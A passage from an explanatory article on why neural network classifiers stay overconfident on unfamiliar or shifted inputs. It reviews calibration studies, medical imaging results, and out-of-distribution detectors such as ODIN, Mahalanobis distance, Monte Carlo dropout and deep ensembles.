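where A measures how much the learned weights differ between classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, an input at a distance of 2.2 from the nearest example gets between 9% and 11% for every class.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that the noise that fooled their digit classifier in 98% of cases never fooled a shallow RBF network. But the RBF network's average confidence on ordinary test digits was only 61%, and they found that RBF units do not generalize well because they respond only near specific points. A linear unit responds to everything in a certain direction, which helps it recognize a new photograph of a cat but also makes it respond too strongly to things that are not cats. The researchers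 also tried deeper networks with RBF-like units, but could not get the training error down.

They saw a trade-off in the nearly linear units that developers use to make networks easy to train, because the same linearity leads to extreme outputs on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) returned to RBF networks with a more general design and a threshold for rejecting inputs. Hein and colleagues, who had proved the guarantee for the RBF version, wrote that obtaining a similar one for a class of neural networks was a very important open problem.

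### Can the confidence be corrected afterwards?

Developers can try to correct a network's confidence scores without changing the network itself. Temperature scaling, one of the calibration methods that Guo and colleagues tested, divides every logit by a constant T before applying softmax. Developers choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution.

Dividing the logits by a constant temperature T cannot prevent overconfidence far from the training data. With T = 2, a logit gap of 10 becomes 5 and the confidence falls from over 99.99% to 99.3%, but doubling the input restores the gap of 10. The gap grows without limit as the input is scaled up, so a fixed T only means that the network becomes nearly certain farther from the training data. A rule that rejects inputs below some confidence fails for the same reason.

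*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proposed a correction that grows with the size of the input. Ordinary training produces a single value for each weight and ignores any uncertainty the data leave about it. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights and averages the predictions from many plausible settings. Far from the training data, small differences between these settings lead to large differences in the logits, so the averaged prediction is less confident.

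Their cheapest version does this only for the last layer and needs no retraining. It places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, with a width that depends on how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. For two classes, the logit gap m is then replaced approximately by

m / √(1 + (π/8)v),

where v is the variance of the gap across the plausible weights. Suppose m = 2 and v = 4. The ordinary confidence is 88%, and the Bayesian one is 78%. If the features entering the last layer become ten times larger, m rises to 20 and v to 400. The ordinary confidence is now practically 100%, but the Bayesian one is 83%, and no further scaling takes it past 84%.

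Kristiadi and colleagues proved, for two-class problems only, that the method keeps confidence below a limit that is less than 100%. That limit need not be near the 50% that would express complete ignorance, and it can be very high if the data leave little uncertainty about the weights in some direction.

In experiments with two classes and noise scaled by 100, ordinary networks had an average confidence of about 99% or more, while the Bayesian versions had between 51% and 68%. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes and noise scaled by 2,000, the Bayesian method lowered confidence from 99% to 17%, while temperature scaling left it at 98%. On MNIST, however, treating only the last layer as uncertain failed, with an average confidence of 99.9% on the noise. Treating every layer as uncertain took more computation but lowered this to 56%.

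The gains were much smaller on unfamiliar photographs. For the CIFAR-10 network, the last-layer method raised AUROC from 95.8% to 96.4% on house numbers and from 91.9% to 92.7% on a set of photographed scenes. Kristiadi and colleagues had used random noise to tune the method, which may have favoured it in the noise tests. The method works well for the problem that the theorem describes, but most unfamiliar inputs present a different problem.

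A follow-up the same year, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), removed the confidence that remained far from the training data. In the original method, the variance v grows with the square of the distance, so its square root grows as fast as m and the ratio of m to that square root approaches a constant. The extension adds uncertainty whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, so the ratio shrinks to zero and the class probabilities become equal. Near the data, the added uncertainty is negligible and leaves predictions almost unchanged.

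Combining several networks does not give the same guarantee. Ulmer and Cinà studied ensembles, which average separately trained networks, and dropout, which averages repeated runs with some units randomly switched off. They proved that, under similar conditions on the weights, several common measures of uncertainty settle at a fixed level as one feature grows. That level may be high if the networks disagree, but an input a thousand times too large looks no more suspicious than one a hundred times too large.

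### Are unfamiliar inputs really far away?

Most unfamiliar images have pixel values of ordinary size rather than being scaled-up copies of familiar ones, and the network's response to them depends on their content. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that this response is often less confident than the theorem might suggest.

They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on altered or different data, such as sketches of objects that appeared only as photographs in training. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a small model to tell it apart from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the network's predictions came, on average, to a constant that was roughly the best prediction possible without using the input. For ten equally common classes, that prediction is 10% for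 each.

Kang and colleagues propose that a trained network's weights respond strongly to only a few combinations of features. Unfamiliar images match these combinations less well than training images do, so their signal weakens from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants dominate the output. This is consistent with Hein and colleagues' ReLU theorem because Kang and colleagues' own theorem limits the size of the inputs. The ReLU theorem lets inputs grow without limit, and a large enough input can produce a strong signal even if it matches the weights poorly.

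Many newer networks also counteract size directly with layer normalization, which rescales the values within a layer to a common size and is standard in the transformers behind today's language models. Ziomek and colleagues proved that including it even once keeps a network's average output bounded, however far the input lies from the data. Their theorem concerns infinitely wide networks trained to predict numbers, but small networks behaved the same way in their tests. A classifier with bounded logits can still be highly confident, since even a logit gap capped at 10 allows a confidence of over 99.99%.

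The drift that Kang and colleagues observed is towards a constant that reflects how common each class was in training, so it does not always make a network more cautious. If 95% of a hospital's training scans were healthy, the network's prediction for a completely unfamiliar scan would drift towards 95% confidence that the patient is healthy.

Kang and colleagues showed how much the choice of default matters in a task that gave 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. A standard classifier, which wasn't trained on when to decline, almost never did. A network trained to predict the points for each option declined more often as the images became less familiar, because guessing blindly among ten classes loses 3.5 points on average.

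They found exceptions to the drift, including images altered to mislead the network, and could not say in general which kinds of unfamiliar data would cause it. Their measurements are also averages over whole datasets, and a network can become less confident on average while still being nearly certain about some images it gets wrong.

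## How wrong and how confident are networks on shifted data in practice?

People are much more likely to give a network a blurred photograph, a picture of an unusual dog breed or a scan from another hospital than scaled-up noise or patterns evolved to fool it. To find out whether a network fails silently on these more likely inputs, researchers have to measure its confidence as well as its accuracy, because accuracy alone cannot show whether users would get a warning.

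### Overconfidence on familiar data

Many networks are overconfident even on new data from the same source as their training data. Guo and colleagues tested image and document classifiers on such data and found expected calibration errors mostly between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a five-layer design from 1998, although the deeper network was more accurate.

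"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2017) found that calibration got worse as networks were made deeper or wider. The paper did not claim that size caused the overconfidence, but one of its training runs suggests how overconfidence can arise. Late in training, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on the same images rose, which means that it got more answers right but its probabilities became less accurate.

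Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, so overconfidence is easy to correct on familiar data. But Guo and colleagues used no shifted data, and their results don't show whether the correction still works when the data comes from a different source.

### Growing corruption

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images distorted in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. The distortions didn't change the correct labels, so this was a covariate shift. The table gives the expected calibration error across the 80 distorted versions of each test set.

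| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax confidence | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions but much less well for strong ones, because its constant corrects only for the overconfidence on clean images, which is smaller than on distorted images. Ensembles held up best, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help, so the advantage of ensembles does not come from size alone.

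Results on other data were more mixed. For a network that predicts clicks on advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by randomly replacing some of the input categories. On this shifted data, temperature scaling raised the median calibration error from 9.7% to 11.3%. On handwritten digits, a Bayesian method beat ensembles under strong shift, but the researchers struggled to get it to work on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

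They also tested a realistic semantic shift. Classifiers trained to recognize DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria were given a mixture of those classes and 60 others. Of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence, even the best method got fewer than 65% right. That figure depends on how many unknown bacteria the mixture contains, but classifiers commonly receive inputs from classes they weren't trained on. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in medical diagnosis.

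Most of the shifts in this study were synthetic. They show how calibration changes as distortion increases, but not how often a working camera would produce images that distorted.

### New breeds, ages and species

In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem (2020) used undistorted photographs instead. They left some kinds of people or animals out of training, then tested the network on them. Each unfamiliar image still had a correct answer among the network's labels.

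| Task | In training | Unfamiliar | Wrong labels, familiar and unfamiliar | Calibration error, familiar and unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | Ages 18 to 59 | Younger or older people | 2.8% and 14.7% | 1.3% and 10.9% |
| Cat or dog | 29 breeds | 8 other breeds | 1.6% and 9.5% | 1.0% and 7.8% |
| Mammal, bird, fish, or reptile or amphibian | Half of the animal classes | The other half | 10.4% and 29.1% | 4.8% and 18.7% |

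The cat and dog figures suggest that the network's confidence would give a user little warning. If the network was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, average confidence was about 99% for familiar breeds and 98% for new ones, a fall of about one percentage point, while accuracy fell by eight.

High confidence thresholds gave less protection than they seemed to. In the task with faces, predictions with at least 99% confidence were 12 times as likely to be wrong when the person's age was outside the training range.

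Calibration suffered much less when the shift was small. In a fourth task, Li and Hoiem trained a network to find 20 kinds of object in one photo collection and tested it on another. Both collections were gathered from Flickr in similar ways, and calibration error rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%.

Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error on new breeds from 7.8% to 6.0%, and an ensemble of calibrated networks reduced it to 4.2%. The temperature that suited familiar images was too low for unfamiliar ones, so Li and Hoiem tried raising it for images that an OOD detector scored as novel. But they had to choose the strength of this adjustment on familiar images, which contained almost nothing novel, and the best setting was usually zero. The method worked well when they tuned it with unfamiliar images, but a developer who had none could not do this.

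The main experiments used one fairly small network, although a second design led to the same conclusions. The unfamiliar test sets contained only kinds of images missing from training. A pet classifier in ordinary use would receive both familiar and unfamiliar kinds, so its overall error rate would rise by less.

### Pneumonia detectors in other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a shift that arises whenever a hospital adopts software developed elsewhere. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on some of these sources and tested them on others. Their main measure was AUROC, which here measures how well a network ranks scans with pneumonia above scans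 without it.

| Training scans | AUROC on new scans from the same source | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75.0% | 69.5% at Mount Sinai, 72.5% in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 80.2% | 71.7% at NIH, 75.6% in Indiana |
| Both | 93.1% | 81.5% in Indiana |

Three of the five drops were statistically significant. The other two came from testing single-source networks in Indiana, where there were only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a real decline.

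The 93.1% for the combined network was misleading. About 34% of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH scans, so a rule based only on which hospital a scan came from reached 86.1%. A network could easily learn a similar rule. When Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the source of a scan, it was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from these two sources. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image.

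To test whether such clues caused the drop, they built new training sets that differed only in each hospital's rate of pneumonia. With a rate of 5% at both Mount Sinai and NIH, AUROC was 73.9% on scans from those hospitals and 73.2% on scans from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 89.9% on scans from those hospitals but fell to 64.1% on scans from Indiana.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so these results do not show whether the networks were overconfident. The paper's calibration plots give some indication, since their slope is 1 when predicted probabilities match actual rates of pneumonia. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH scans and 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai scans. The first network predicted far too much pneumonia and the second far too little, as one would expect given how much more common the disease was at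 Mount Sinai.

Some of the decline may also come from differences in labeling. At Mount Sinai, a scan was labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used.

### A gradual decline can still be silent

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) found that the accuracy of image classifiers mostly declined gradually as images were degraded, though faster for some degradations than others. Lohn disputes both parts of what critics often mean by calling neural networks brittle: that they work very well within certain limits, and that they break as soon as an input falls outside them. He took five networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on 1,000 images degraded in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and covering part of the picture, at ten strengths each. Under heavy blur, accuracy levelled off well above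 chance. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch that hid the same share of the image.

Lohn found a similar pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system. It got 3.1% of words wrong on one set of newspaper text read aloud, compared with 5.0% for human transcribers. On speech with an Indian accent, the system and the humans both got about 22% wrong. On recordings made in noisy places, the humans got 11.8% wrong and the system 21.6%, though it still got most words right. Some of the accents and noises may have been in its training data, so these tests may understate the effect of a real shift.

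Lohn measured accuracy but not confidence. His results are good evidence against sudden collapse, but they do not show that confidence fell enough to warn of the decline. For example, increasing blur might lower a network's accuracy from 95% to 90%, 80% and then 65%, while its average confidence falls from 96% to 94%, 90% and then 84%. Both fall gradually, but the gap between them grows from 1 point to 19. Ovadia and colleagues found a widening gap of this kind on corrupted images.

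A collapse in accuracy might be safer than a small decline in one respect, because people would notice it. Doctors would soon stop using a diagnostic network that began to misread most scans. But if its error rate rose from 5% to 10%, they would probably have to compare its answers with later diagnoses to find out, and its high confidence would give them no reason to start. Even when accuracy over 1,000 images declines slowly as blur increases, the label for a single image may change from right to wrong between one level of blur and the next.

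Lohn argues that networks are not reliable enough even on familiar data. A system that classifies ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet even the least demanding failure rate in aviation software standards, one failure in a thousand hours. He also argues that detecting unfamiliar inputs has limited value for a machine with no safe way to stop. A car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger, so its developers need to know how well it will drive in unfamiliar conditions as well as whether it can recognize them.

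### Newer image models

Some newer networks have been better calibrated on shifted images than on familiar ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent ImageNet models with three older ones and found that the recent models were underconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86% of the time with an average confidence of about 77%. On new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, calibration error rose by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points for the older models but fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the recent ones.

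This improvement comes partly from two errors cancelling out. Shift still raised confidence relative to accuracy, though by less than in older networks. The recent models were underconfident on familiar images, so shift brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence. It cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on familiar images from 9.4% to 1.6%, but it made another recent model, EVA, worse calibrated on strongly distorted images.

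The advantage also shrank outside everyday photographs. Hekler and colleagues retrained some of the models to classify skin lesions and then distorted the test images. Calibration error rose with the error rate for every design, including the recent ones. They concluded that the robustness on ImageNet came mainly from earlier training on huge numbers of similar images, which medical developers usually do not have.

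Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, ran a broader test with 420 models and eight tasks. They used natural shifts, such as mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different staining and wildlife photographs from new places. Models adapted from foundation models (large networks already trained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. Ensembles still helped, and ensembles of adapted models did best. For single models, including some unrelated photographs of textures when fitting the temperature also helped. But improving calibration on shifted data often worsened it on familiar data.

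Networks still perform worse on medical images from unfamiliar hospitals. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from Stanford and tested them on another collection. AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 93.5% to 81.0% for one network and from 91.4% to 83.6% for the other, so the network that was better on the Stanford data was worse on the new data. For detecting fluid around the lungs, AUROC fell by between seven and eight points for both.

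When the networks were wrong on the new scans, their average confidence was between 70% and 83%. Confidence in a yes-or-no answer cannot fall below 50%, and even a perfectly calibrated network makes some confident errors, so the calibration errors for fluid, 10% and 18%, are clearer evidence of a problem. Temperature scaling increased the average confidence on wrong answers in all four combinations of network and disease, to between 74% and 86%. The networks had been underconfident on the Stanford validation images, so the correction raised their confidence on all images.

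Zhang and colleagues used two older network designs and only 202 Stanford images for validation, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Newer medical models that combine images with text have a related weakness. *MVC-Bench* (2026) compared seven calibration methods on eight such models and found that a method's rank on familiar data poorly predicted its rank on data from elsewhere. For most of the models tested on photographs of the retina, the two rankings were unrelated or tended to be reversed.

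## Can a trained classifier's own scores and features expose unfamiliar inputs?

A classifier that is too confident about unfamiliar inputs may still produce different confidence scores, logits and features (the values in its earlier layers) than it does for familiar ones. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers proposed several detectors that look for these differences. Most work with an already trained network, so developers can add one without changing the network's answers.

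### Confidence is a poor percentage but a useful ranking

The baseline detector of Hendrycks and Gimpel scores each input by the network's confidence,

s(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x),

where pₖ(x) is the softmax probability of class k for the input x. Its only setting is the threshold, which developers can choose using familiar inputs alone.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Average confidence on them | AUROC |
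|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten characters from other scripts | 86% | 96% |
| Handwritten digits | Noise drawn from a bell curve | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 92% | 85% |
| Newspaper sentences | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newspaper sentences | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

The 91% confidence on noise is absurd as a probability of being right, because an image of noise has no right answer. Yet the same confidence score had an AUROC of 90% for separating digits from noise, which means that the digit received the higher confidence in about nine out of ten pairs of a digit and a noise image.

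Both can be true because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose most real digits receive more than 99.9% confidence and most noise images between 80% and 99%. A threshold of 99.5% would separate them well, but a person who saw "95%" next to a noise image would be badly misled. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the probability is misleading on its own, but that comparing it with the network's usual confidence on familiar inputs often reveals an unfamiliar one.

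The same score also finds ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-10 test images, a correct prediction had higher confidence than a wrong one in 93% of pairs.

The last two rows of the table come from a network that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. On weblogs, its confidence averaged 93%, and the AUROC was 61%, not far above chance. They attribute this to weblogs being closer in style to newspaper writing than tweets are. Many words in a weblog are also ordinary words used in ordinary ways, so high confidence in their labels may be justified.

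That excuse does not apply when the unfamiliar inputs belong to new classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained another network to sort messages from 15 online discussion groups by topic, then gave it messages from five other groups. Every answer it could give for those messages was wrong, but the baseline's AUROC was only 75%. Even in the paper that introduced it, the baseline was weaker on near-OOD inputs than on far-OOD ones.

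### ODIN

In 2017, Liang and colleagues made two changes to the baseline that improved it greatly on some tests. They named the resulting detector ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks".

The first change is to divide the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax:

Sₖ(x; T) = exp(fₖ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T),

where fₖ(x) is the logit of class k. This is the formula for temperature scaling, but ODIN uses it for detection instead of calibration. Liang and colleagues tried values of T up to 1,000, which make all the probabilities nearly equal. The percentages are then useless as confidence, but with three or more classes a change of temperature can also change the order in which the detector ranks images.

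Suppose a network that classifies images as dog, cat or truck gives a photograph of a dog the logits 10, 9 and 0, and an unfamiliar image the logits 5, 3 and 3.

| Image | Logits | Largest probability at T = 1 | Largest probability at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10, 9, 0 | 73.1% | 33.46% |
| Unfamiliar image | 5, 3, 3 | 78.7% | 33.38% |

At the ordinary temperature the unfamiliar image scores higher, because the dog image's cat logit is close to its dog logit, which lowers its score. At T = 1,000 the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others. That gap is 5.5 for the dog and 2 for the unfamiliar image, so the dog now scores higher. Liang and colleagues observed this pattern in real networks. A CIFAR-10 dog had a high logit for cat but much lower ones for cars and trucks, whereas an unfamiliar image's logits below the top one were closer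 together.

The second change is to alter the image slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)),

where S is the largest of the class probabilities. The gradient ∇ₓ indicates, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the score. ODIN moves every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises it, then runs the network again on the altered image. An adversarial attack, which makes small changes to an image to cause a wrong answer, uses the same kind of calculation in the opposite direction.

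The alteration raises the scores of both familiar and unfamiliar images, usually by different amounts. For small ε, the logarithm of the score rises by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images, so two images with the same score before the change often have different scores after it. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

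ODIN leaves the network unchanged, yet it reduced FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a network design called DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with crops from ImageNet photographs as the unfamiliar images. With a second design, FPR@95 on the same images fell less, from 38.9% to 23.4%. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, FPR@95 on shrunken photographs of scenes fell from 83.3% to 44.0%.

ODIN hardly helped when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data. Liang and colleagues trained networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as unfamiliar inputs. With DenseNet, ODIN lowered FPR@95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%, so the detector still accepted about four in five images from the 20 held-out classes.

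Liang and colleagues tuned T and ε on images from the same unfamiliar dataset as the test images, which developers would not have in practice. They reported that the choice of tuning dataset did not seem to matter, which would make this a minor problem, but a test the following year gave reason to doubt that finding.

### Distance from the training data's features

Softmax confidence can be high even for an input far from every training example. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed using the network's features to measure an input's distance from the training examples instead.

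Their method first runs the training images through the network and records the features, for example those in the next-to-last layer. It computes the average feature vector μ꜀ for each class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how training images typically spread out around their class average. The score of a new input x with features f(x) is

M(x) = max꜀ −(f(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ꜀).

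The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the usual spread. Suppose a class average is at (0, 0), and the two features vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the average. But the first is one standard deviation away, giving a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1, while the second is four standard deviations away, giving 16, so it is much more unusual. The detector flags an input if its distance to the nearest class is too large.

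Lee and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect this to work. If the features of each class followed a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional form of the bell curve, and all classes had the same spread, then the probability of each class given the features would have the form of a softmax classifier. They reasoned that the features of a trained softmax classifier might therefore follow such distributions. Other distributions can also lead to softmax probabilities, so the theory does not guarantee this. But they also found that assigning each image to the class whose average features were nearest was as accurate as using the network's softmax output.

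The method's success may not depend on class structure. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version ignoring class labels and measuring distance from the training data as a whole performed as well as the original.

The method achieved its best results by adding two steps to the basic distance score. For a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographed house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the basic score caught 55% of them at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. The softmax baseline caught 32% and ODIN caught 87%. Lee and colleagues raised their method's result to 96% by slightly altering each image, as ODIN does, and combining distances from several layers of the network.

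The method combines the layers by taking a weighted sum of their scores. A small classifier learns the weights from examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In the main experiments, the unfamiliar examples used to learn the weights and to choose the size of the alteration came from the same dataset as the test images. When the detector was tested on house numbers, for example, it had already learned which layers were best for recognizing them.

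Lee and colleagues acknowledged that developers often have no such examples, so they repeated the experiments using adversarial images instead, which developers can make from their own training data. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images (100% minus FPR@95) that each method caught with the 34-layer network.

| Training data and unfamiliar images | Baseline | ODIN, tuned on the unfamiliar dataset | ODIN, tuned on adversarial images | Mahalanobis, tuned on the unfamiliar dataset | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images |
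|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, scenes | 45.4% | 73.8% | 70.0% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 32.5% | 86.6% | 40.3% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-100, scenes | 18.8% | 45.6% | 31.6% | 90.9% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 20.3% | 62.7% | 12.2% | 91.9% | 41.9% |

The Mahalanobis detector still beat ODIN in every case Lee and colleagues tried, and it lost almost nothing on CIFAR-10 with scenes. But the CIFAR-100 results do not support their conclusion that developers could tune it without unfamiliar examples and keep its performance. On CIFAR-100, the share of house numbers caught fell by more than half, and ODIN did worse than the baseline it was meant to improve on. A developer with no unfamiliar examples should expect results closer to those in the adversarial columns.

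In their 2025 critique of OOD detection, Li and colleagues identify another reason tuning matters so much. The Mahalanobis distance includes every direction in which features can vary, but only some directions separate familiar inputs from a given kind of unfamiliar one. In four networks trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most useful directions raised AUROC by an average of more than 10 percentage points. Finding those directions required the unfamiliar images, and directions chosen for one unfamiliar dataset gave worse results on others.

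### Disagreement among networks

Training data do not determine how a network responds to many unfamiliar inputs, so two networks trained on the same data may respond differently. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles both use this disagreement as a warning sign.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units in the network at each step, which helps to prevent it from fitting the training examples too closely. Developers normally stop doing this once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed continuing to switch off random units when the network is in use. The method runs the same input through the network T times, with different units off each time, and averages the predictions:

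p(y|x) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(y|x, Wₜ),

where Wₜ stands for the weights that remain active in run t. Suppose that in ten runs on a picture of an airplane, a network predicts cat with 95% confidence six times and dog with 95% confidence four times. The average probability of cat is 59%, so the combined prediction is much less confident than any single run.

Gal and Ghahramani also showed that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that defines a probability distribution over the functions that could explain the data. On this interpretation, the random runs are samples from that distribution, and their spread measures uncertainty about which function is correct.

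One demonstration used networks trained on a few hundred measurements of carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii to make a prediction far beyond the period covered. The ordinary network confidently predicted an implausible value. With Monte Carlo dropout, the prediction was still implausible, but its wide range of uncertainty signaled that it might be wrong.

Monte Carlo dropout works with any network already trained with dropout, and it needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs. Its main setting is the share of units to switch off. It requires T runs of the network for each input, although these can happen in parallel.

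Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, questioned the Bayesian interpretation of dropout because uncertainty about a model should depend on the training data, but developers often choose the dropout rate without reference to the data. The researchers thought it more plausible that dropout works by averaging many networks that share weights, which suggested averaging networks that share no weights.

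A deep ensemble consists of several networks, typically five, with the same design and training data. Each starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different order. The method averages the networks' class probabilities for each new input. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained on adversarial images, an optional step that helped in some tests. Giving each network a different random sample of the data made the results worse, because each network then had fewer distinct examples to learn from.

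They trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on printed letters, measuring uncertainty by entropy:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ.

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. On letters, entropy rose much faster as networks were added to an ensemble than as runs were added to Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout still gave some letters an entropy close to zero. The same pattern appeared with a network trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs.

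They then mixed digits and letters and measured accuracy only on inputs where the network's confidence exceeded a threshold. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy was low even at high thresholds because the network confidently classified many letters as digits. Ensembles made far fewer such errors.

Ensembles deserve more credit for these results than detectors tuned on the same kind of unfamiliar images used in the test, because Lakshminarayanan and colleagues needed little tuning and used no unfamiliar examples for it. Ensembles also improve ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, combining five networks reduced the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%. When Ovadia and colleagues later compared methods on distorted images, ensembles held up best. Their drawback is that five networks need about five times the computation and memory of one.

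An ensemble's networks can also agree on an unfamiliar input because it happens to match features they have all learned. Networks with the same design, data and task tend to learn similar features, and nothing in the training makes them disagree about such an input. Among the letters, for example, the ensemble agreed most on "I", which looks like a handwritten 1.

### Uncertainty about the label is not unfamiliarity

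Softmax confidence, ODIN and the average prediction of an ensemble all measure how strongly the evidence favours one known label over the others. Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, which is doubt about which of these labels is correct, from OOD uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution. They argue that a detector that uses label uncertainty to measure OOD uncertainty will flag some familiar inputs and miss some unfamiliar ones, however well it measures label uncertainty.

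First, familiar inputs can have high label uncertainty. A photograph in ImageNet may show a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, and all three are ImageNet classes. A good classifier should split its probability among them, even though the photograph comes from the training distribution. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty-based scores distinguished such images from images of classes outside ImageNet with an AUROC of only about 60%.

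Second, unfamiliar inputs can have low label uncertainty. On photographs of striped textures, the classifiers' uncertainty had about the same distribution as on familiar photographs, and every uncertainty-based score performed close to chance. Li and colleagues also tested 14 image models trained or adapted for ImageNet. Averaged over all the tests, detectors using softmax confidence and similar scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images when set to accept 95% of familiar ones (FPR@95).

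They found even higher rates with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The model was right 96.3% of the time on familiar data. Its FPR@95 was over 95% on SNLI, a second collection of sentence pairs, and over 92% on QNLI, which pairs questions with passages that may answer them. The SNLI result is weaker evidence of danger than it looks, because SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so a confident answer may well be correct. Confidence is harder to defend on QNLI because the task is different.

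Supporters of ensembles and Bayesian methods have a reply. They accept that ambiguity between labels should not count as unfamiliarity, and they separate it from uncertainty about the model's parameters. The separation uses entropy:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement.

The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty, the ambiguity that would remain even if we knew the correct parameters. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to determine the parameters.

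Suppose two networks both give a blurred photograph a 50% probability of being a cat and 50% of being a dog. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.69, and so does each network's own prediction, so disagreement, which is the difference between the two, is zero. Now suppose one network gives an airplane a 99% probability of being a cat and the other gives it a 99% probability of being a dog. The average prediction is still 50% each, with an entropy of 0.69, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, so disagreement is 0.63. A detector based on disagreement would correctly accept the blurred photograph and flag the airplane.

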